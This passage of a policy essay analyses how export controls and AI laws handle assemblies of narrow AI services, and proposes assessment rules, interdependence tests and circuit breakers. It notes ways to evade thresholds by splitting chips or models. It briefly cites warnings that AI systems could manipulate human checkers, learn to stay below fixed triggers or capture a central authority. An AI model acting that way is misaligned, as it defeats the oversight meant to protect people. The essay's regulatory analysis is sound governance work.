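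The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the old rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The bureau dropped the bandwidth test and adopted total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 624 × 8, or 4,992. The A800 has the same TPP, which is above the new threshold of 4,800. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) confirms that the new rules cover both the A800 and the H800.

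Customers could also have avoided a threshold for TPP alone by buying more, smaller chips. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The table shows what happens if a designer divides a hypothetical chip into equal pieces.

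| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole design | 4,800 | 800 | 6.0 | Strictest controls |
| One half | 2,400 | 400 | 6.0 | Strictest controls |
| One third | 1,600 | 267 | 6.0 | Strictest controls |
| One quarter | 1,200 | 200 | 6.0 | Below the AI chip thresholds |
| One third, spread over a larger area | 1,600 | 550 | 2.9 | Below the AI chip thresholds |

Density is a good defence against splitting because dividing a chip reduces its performance and area by the same proportion, so its density stays the same. The designer can still avoid the controls by making the pieces very small, but then the customer has to connect more of them. Spreading the circuits out also works, but in this example it takes about twice as much silicon for the same performance. Chips between the two extremes fall under lighter controls. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data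 centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, even if they are dense.

Regulators would have trouble finding an equivalent for AI services. When a general system is divided into narrow ones, none of the parts is general, so a regulator would need a property that the parts still have. One candidate is the ability to accept tasks from other systems and return results they can use, but much harmless software can do that too.

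### Counting the whole pile

The density test still applies to one chip at a time. A separate rule covers the finished machine and requires a licence for many goods if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The definition of a supercomputer depends on the machine's combined computing power within a given volume, whatever its parts are.

Companies that commented on the 2022 rules explained why this is hard to track. An installation might be below the threshold when an exporter supplies it, and its owner might later quietly upgrade it with parts from someone else. One company called the threshold a moving target. Another pointed out that Chinese users could rent computing power in other countries without importing any chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern. An assembly of AI services would be even harder to track, because its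 owner could add a service in minutes without a shipment.

In January 2025, the bureau issued a rule that limited the total TPP of the chips most countries could import. Each country's limit was 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders and sales to buyers the bureau had approved in advance did not count towards the limit. In May, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

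The TPP and density thresholds still determine which AI chips need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refuses licences for China, but in January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

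Under this cap, a maker that had supplied 200,000 chips to American customers could send up to 100,000 to China. If its American sales doubled, its exports could double too, so the cap doesn't fix how much computing power China can assemble. But applicants must state the combined TPP of the chips they want to export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so officials have the figure they would need for a fixed limit.

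### What AI laws add up

The main AI laws also use computation thresholds, but none adds up the capabilities of separate models. The table shows how they would treat an assembly of narrow models from different makers. The wording for New York comes from the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025.

| Law | What it regulates | What it adds up | Does it cover the assembly? |
|---|---|---|---|
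| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A model that "displays significant generality" | The computation behind one model | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system with a listed purpose | Nothing, since purpose decides | Only if the assembly has such a purpose |
| California SB 53 | A large model "designed for generality of output" | One model's training, and the revenue of affiliated companies | No |
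| New York RAISE Act | "An artificial intelligence model" above certain thresholds | A developer's spending on all its frontier models | No |

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models, which are trained components, from systems, which combine a model with an interface and whatever else people need to use it. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose system must be able to serve a variety of purposes and must also be "based on a general-purpose AI model". An assembly made entirely of narrow models therefore does not qualify as a general-purpose system, even if it can do as many things as a general model.

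In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, even if their training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, but only if they are general-purpose.

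Suppose twelve companies each train one of the manufacturer's services with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each service is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the total of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP is more than ten times that threshold. The Act doesn't combine the figures, and the threshold wouldn't apply to the services anyway because they are narrow.

The EU does prevent developers from avoiding the presumption by splitting the training of a single model. They have to add up the computation used for the first training run, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If these took 6 × 10²⁴, 2 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption applies.

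The rule for companies that modify someone else's model is looser. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If twelve companies each adapt the same model with a tenth of the original computation, together they use more than the first developer did, but none becomes a provider. Adapting a model to one narrow task usually takes far less than a tenth.

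### The duties of an integrator

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to covering an assembly. They apply to listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or operating critical infrastructure, however many models the system contains. The manufacturer's scheduling service would be high-risk if it assigned tasks to workers based on their behaviour. If the manufacturer combined several services into a system for this purpose and used it under its own name, it would be the provider of the whole system and would have to manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose also becomes its provider.

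The provider of a high-risk system will also need written agreements with its component suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This approach is sensible when a system has one integrator, who can ask suppliers what each component will accept and how it fails. It is less useful for a market of services with no integrator.

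The other limitation is that a dangerous ability does not by itself make a system high-risk. A company might connect a narrow model that designs proteins to services that plan experiments and order materials. Together they might produce something very harmful, but unless the company intended the system for a listed use, neither the high-risk rules nor those for general-purpose models would apply. If the company added a general model as the controller, that model's provider would have to give the company documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. The combined system could then count as a general-purpose system, although that status alone brings few duties.

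### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, regulates companies that train "frontier models". A frontier model is one that was trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. As in the EU, the developer must count the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as those used in the original training.

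The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law counts the revenue of all companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid these duties by moving its sales into subsidiaries. But the law has no similar rule for models. A company could train ten general models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and connect them, and none would count as a frontier model.

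SB 53 does address combinations in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A frontier model that directed the manufacturer's services would probably have contributed materially to a disaster they caused. But the law would not apply to even a very large disaster if a small controller directed the services, because no frontier model would be involved.

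The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered any AI model, even a narrow one, whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, which was a step towards regulating families of related systems. But a developer could have spent $100 million distilling a thousand narrow services, at $100,000 each, without any of them reaching that threshold. After Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act, amendments brought it closer to California's law, which also assesses models one at a time.

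The Illinois bill on liability for critical harms uses the category of "frontier developer" to decide who gets protection rather than who has duties. A company that made only narrow components would not qualify for the bill's exemption, so it would remain liable under ordinary law. But victims would still have to show which component's maker was at fault.

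## Which unit a two-property rule should assess

Aguirre recommends assemblies of AI components and traditional software as an alternative to AGI. No component would come close to AGI, and only the whole would be highly general and highly capable. He cites Drexler's services as a detailed version of the idea. Such systems might take more engineering effort than one enormous network, but he expects limits on computation to make them the more practical choice. A rule that put every general assembly in the strictest tier would discourage the design he prefers. But he accepts such systems only if people strictly control the whole, and a rule that assessed only components could not enforce that.

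### Control of the whole

Aguirre's account of strict control requires people to be closely involved in what the system does and not to leave key decisions to it. Where the system acts alone, its developers must also guarantee limits on what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability and a reason to believe it, like the failure rates engineers publish for safety-critical machines.

If people really make the key decisions, the assembly has generality and intelligence but little autonomy. Its lighter treatment then follows from the ordinary rule, because it has only two of the three properties. On this reading, the passage on composites already applies the two-property rule to the assembly as a whole. A general assembly that ran a company unsupervised would have all three properties and would need the guarantees of the strictest tier.

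Guarantees for the components would not be enough. Suppose each of the manufacturer's twelve services has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major failure in a year. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 12 in 10,000, which may be acceptable. A million components with the same guarantee could have 100 major failures a year. Neither figure includes failures in which every component works as promised, as most of the trading programs did in the Flash Crash.

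The essay's legal provisions are less clear about combined systems. They offer the safe harbours to an "AI" or a "model", so a developer can claim the safe harbour for narrow AI for one service, whatever its customers connect it to. Strict liability applies to the "creation and operation" of an advanced AI system, so it would cover the manufacturer as operator only if a court counted all twelve services as one system.

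The definition of "narrow" also does not account for what a system could do after a modest modification. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how researchers adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict how several proteins fit together and whether a small change to a human protein would disrupt its function. AlphaFold would probably still count as narrow after these changes, but its scope was clearly less fixed than its original task suggests. Regulators could also assess whether a system would stay narrow after modest modification, and count connecting it to other systems as a modification.

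### Counting the computation

The essay's method for counting computation suits assemblies much better than its safe harbours do. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed an output, including the training of every network that contributed to it. If eight of the manufacturer's services contributed to an order for brackets, the total would include the training of all eight. A small model's total would also include the training of any larger model it was trained to imitate.

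This last provision would affect many specialised services. The safe harbour for low computation must set its limits at no more than a tenth of the caps, so its training limit would be 10²⁶ FLOP or less. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model above that figure, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A service distilled from one of them could not use this safe harbour, however small the service was, but it could still qualify for the one for narrow systems.

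The cap is ambiguous. The main text limits the total computation behind any output to 10²⁷ FLOP, but the appendices apply that figure to the training of a model. Suppose fifty services, each trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all contribute to one output. Their training adds up to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is twice the limit in the main text, but each service used only one twenty-fifth of the limit in the appendices. A regulator who wanted the cap to cover assemblies would have to choose the version in the main text.

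Even that version would permit enormous assemblies. Aguirre puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of AlphaFold at a 100,000th of this, or 2 × 10²⁰. The cap would therefore allow

10²⁷ / (2 × 10²⁰) = 5,000,000

components of AlphaFold's size, ignoring the computation needed to run them. If each component took a thousand times as much training, there would still be room for 5,000. Nobody knows whether five million such components could be general, but the cap would not prevent anyone from trying.

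The cap on operating speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, is just as permissive for narrow systems. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold takes between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even at the higher figure, an assembly could predict about 56,000 structures a second within the cap. Object recognition for one self-driving car takes at most 10¹⁷ FLOP for four hours of driving, so the cap would allow it for about 14 million cars at once.

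For an assembly with a shared memory, however, the cap on total computation could be strict. Each output may depend on almost everything the assembly has done before, so the computation counted toward the cap keeps growing. An assembly running at the maximum speed would reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, while one running a hundred times more slowly could continue for about 32 years.

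The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Suppose twelve services, each trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, work in sequence. Their total of 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP exceeds the cap. If an engineer substantially rewrites the plan after the sixth service, only the last six count toward the final output, and their total of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP is within the cap. This is reasonable if the engineer is really in charge, but an owner near the cap could pay someone to rewrite plans just to restart the count.

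Better methods will weaken any fixed cap on computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If other AI improved as fast, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would need about 10²⁵ in five years. He accepts that the cap would not be useful for long in that case. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that such caps may not correspond to risky capabilities at all.

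A regulator could set lower limits for dangerous fields. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²³ operations if their data was mainly biological sequences. That limit was a thousandth of the order's general threshold, but AlphaFold's training used 500 times less computation than even the lower limit. Epoch AI also found that a large general model could avoid the lower limit, because it could train on every known protein sequence without biology making up most of its data. Computation limits are a useful backstop against very large single models, but a regulator would still have to decide which systems to assess together.

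### Four rules and six cases

A regulator could assess only components, scoring each AI system as its developer supplies it. Alternatively, it could assess only assemblies, or assess both and apply the stricter result. It could also place the duty on whoever joins the parts, and require that person or company to assess what the connected systems can do. The table applies these rules to six cases:

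- One manufacturer connects its twelve services with a fixed script that always follows the same steps.
- The manufacturer replaces the script with a general controller.
- Twelve owners publish open interfaces, and their services order work from each other.
- A small business buys services from several companies and connects them to a controller itself.
- A person receives each service's results and decides what to do next.
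- A firm uses ordinary payroll software, a spreadsheet and a spam filter.

Each service is autonomous and expert but narrow. In every case except the fixed script and the ordinary software, suppose that the services together cover a wide range of work and can order new services for tasks that none of them can do.

| Case | Components only | Assemblies only | Both | Whoever joins the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
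| Fixed script | Two properties each | Two | Two | The manufacturer finds two |
| General controller | Three only if the controller is itself expert and autonomous | Three | Three | The manufacturer finds three |
| Twelve owners | Two each | Three, but nobody answers for the whole | Three, with owners answering only for their own services | Nobody clearly has the duty |
| Small business | Two each | Three | Three | The business finds three |
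| Human coordinator | Two each | Two or three, depending on the person's role | Two or three | The person's employer must decide which |
| Ordinary software | One at most | One at most, after a pointless assessment | The same | Every firm with two connected programs must check |

A rule that assesses only components is the easiest to enforce, because a developer can test its system before release, but it would miss the combination of a weak controller and expert services.

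Assessing only assemblies would catch this combination, but it would leave a dangerous component unassessed until somebody used it. If a developer published an expert virology system for anyone to download, the regulator could not recall every copy later. It is better to assess both components and assemblies. Component tests don't have to predict every use, and some of the work done for them can be reused when testing assemblies.

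Neither kind of test specifies who must carry it out. The party that joins the parts is usually the best choice, because it chooses the components, knows what passes between them, can disconnect them and can decide whether a person approves the results. For the small business, though, a full safety case could cost more than the services. The seller of the controller could therefore obtain approval for a kit with specified services and limits. The business would need its own approval only if it went beyond those limits. This would fit a footnote in which Aguirre places the burden on those who create, provide or host models, not on end users.

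The human coordinator is harder to judge. In an eight-hour day, a person can spend 72 seconds on each of 400 decisions, but only about seven seconds on each of 4,000. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the volume of interactions could make human checks impractical, and that a capable system could manipulate the people who do them. In their view, a network that hires people for narrow tasks can still be AGI in a weaker sense if it sets the objectives and coordinates the work itself.

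An inspector could test the human coordinator's role by secretly inserting some bad recommendations. If the coordinator approves most of them, the assembly is autonomous in practice. Counting how often the coordinator overrules the services would be less informative, because someone who supervises excellent services may rarely need to overrule them.

### A test for which systems belong together

Regulators still need a way to decide where an assembly ends. The existing laws against splitting rely on several kinds of connection, and four of them can form a test for AI systems that regularly use each other's outputs:

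- Common control: can one person or company change or cut the connections between the systems?
- Interdependence: does the group do much worse when a tester disconnects one system, or several that do the same job?
- Shared objective: do the systems act on the same standing instruction, reward or set of goals?
- Independent use: does a system have substantial uses outside the group?

Systems would count as one assembly if they were interdependent and had either common control or a shared objective. Common control alone would be too broad a test, since a company may own two unrelated services. But if common control were required, the manufacturer could avoid the rule by moving each service into a separate company and giving every service the same instruction to increase the manufacturer's profit.

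A tester could measure interdependence by removing systems from the assembly and counting how many sample jobs it still completes. Suppose it completes 60 jobs out of 100, but only 8 without its design service. The design service clearly belongs to the assembly. Removing one of two delivery services might lower the score only to 59, because the other takes over. If removing both lowers it to 20, delivery matters even though neither service is essential. The tester therefore has to check for substitutes before concluding that a system doesn't matter.

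Under the pipeline rule, a project with uses of its own could count as separate. Most AI services would pass that test easily, since many customers can use the same translator or route planner. If passing it excluded a service from the assembly, almost any group of services could escape assessment. Independent use should instead limit who is responsible. A translator's abilities would count towards the assembly's score, but its supplier would not be responsible for the whole assembly just because one customer connected the translator to eleven other systems.

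The regulator could start with a quick screen to avoid assessing every office computer. It would require a full assessment only if the connected systems could accept jobs that nobody had listed in advance and take consequential actions without a person's decision. Payroll software would meet neither condition. An email assistant built on a general model might accept unfamiliar requests, but it wouldn't need a full assessment if it only drafted messages for a person to send. Screening is important because even cheap assessments add up. If a million firms each had to spend $20,000 on one, the total would be $20 billion.

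When the test is applied to the six cases, the manufacturer's scripted services count as one assembly, but under the screen they do not need a new assessment because they handle only a fixed list of jobs. Their existing duties as systems with two properties still apply. With the general controller, the whole assembly needs an assessment for all three properties, and the manufacturer is responsible. The small business is responsible for the services it connects unless it uses an approved kit. The systems under the human coordinator need an assessment if the planted errors show that the person rarely makes a real decision.

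The twelve owners' services might not count as an assembly if they only trade with each other at market prices, because they would have no common control or shared objective. If the owners form a joint venture with one profit target and a database that all the services use, the owners have both joined the parts and given them an objective. They should then share the duty to assess the whole, but a supplier that only sells to the venture should not have that duty.

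### Objections to assessing assemblies

The candidate test does not count the whole economy as one assembly just because most of it is interdependent. The economy is general, since it designs aircraft, treats patients and learns new trades, but it has neither a single controller nor an objective that all its members pursue. People also make many of its key decisions. A rule about assemblies therefore need not cover every company with a computer. This argument will weaken if companies hand more decisions to AI. But if a few firms then ran most of the economy through connected systems, a regulator would have good reason to assess those firms' systems.

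The rule proposed here wouldn't require suppliers to test their services in every combination, which would be impossible and could seem unfair, since they can't foresee every use. Each supplier would describe what its service accepts, how it fails and what it can do beyond its advertised task. Whoever combined the services would test the combination in use.

Suppliers should still consider obvious uses. A company that publishes an interface for automatic orders can reasonably expect other AI systems to place them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, which would limit the tools and information it could use in a market. A supplier could then test the service for that role, and the market would have to block anything beyond it. But many small permissions can still add up to a dangerous capability.

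A stronger objection is that nobody owns an open network. A network could become general even if each participant connected to only a few suppliers. There might then be nobody with enough information to assess the whole network, or enough authority to stop it.

Tomašev and colleagues would extend their requirement for a verified owner to agents that other agents help to create. They point out that corporate law holds a firm liable as a single entity, and suggest similar arrangements for groups of agents. But a loose network, unlike a firm, may have no assets of its own for a court to seize. Compulsory insurance or deposits could create a fund. If twelve owners each deposited $1 million, the fund would cover only 1.2% of a billion-dollar disaster, so such a fund would work best with many members or large deposits.

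These arrangements also need an operator that can refuse entry. Some networks have one, such as the company that runs a directory or payment system, and a regulator could require it to monitor the whole network and pause dangerous activity. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the network itself, could capture such a central authority. A network with only a public protocol has no operator to regulate. Hardware controls would help little, because narrow services can exchange short messages over the ordinary internet without a fast connection between their chips. The candidate test therefore leaves a gap for networks without an operator, where component rules might be the only ones a government could enforce.

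### A duty for harmful interactions

A separate duty should cover systems that can do serious harm when they interact, even without being general. It should apply to automated decisions in areas such as medicines, electricity, transport and finance, whatever the systems score for autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Suppose 100 hospitals each use 50 doses of a drug a week, and the supplier can deliver 5,500. If every hospital's purchasing service responds to a price rise by ordering 20% extra, the orders total 6,000 and 500 go unfilled. Capping each hospital's order at 110% of its recent use would keep the total at 5,500. A pharmacist could approve more for a hospital with an outbreak, but a service could not exceed the limit by itself.

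Each hospital can set such a limit, but choosing it well requires information from all of them. The duty should therefore have two parts. Anyone who operates an automated system in one of these areas should limit its actions, keep records and take part in joint tests. The operator of the shared market or platform should watch for feedback between systems and be able to slow or pause them together. If there is no such operator, a public authority would have to collect the records and run the tests.

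Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond in stages. For example, the market could first restrict how often a few very active agents can make requests, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. After a full halt, there would be an investigation before normal activity resumed. They also recommend keeping some triggers secret and changing them, because agents may otherwise learn to stay just below a fixed limit. That is sensible for monitoring, but the hospitals would still need to know their ordering limits in advance.

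An automatic pause can cause harm. Stopping every drug order for a day might be worse than paying too much, so hospitals would need an emergency supply and a way for people to continue ordering. The joint tests should include the pause, ideally during a simulated shortage. If an operator ignored the duty and patients suffered, the victims could use that failure as evidence of negligence. They would not have to prove that the purchasing services had become general or had together formed an agent.
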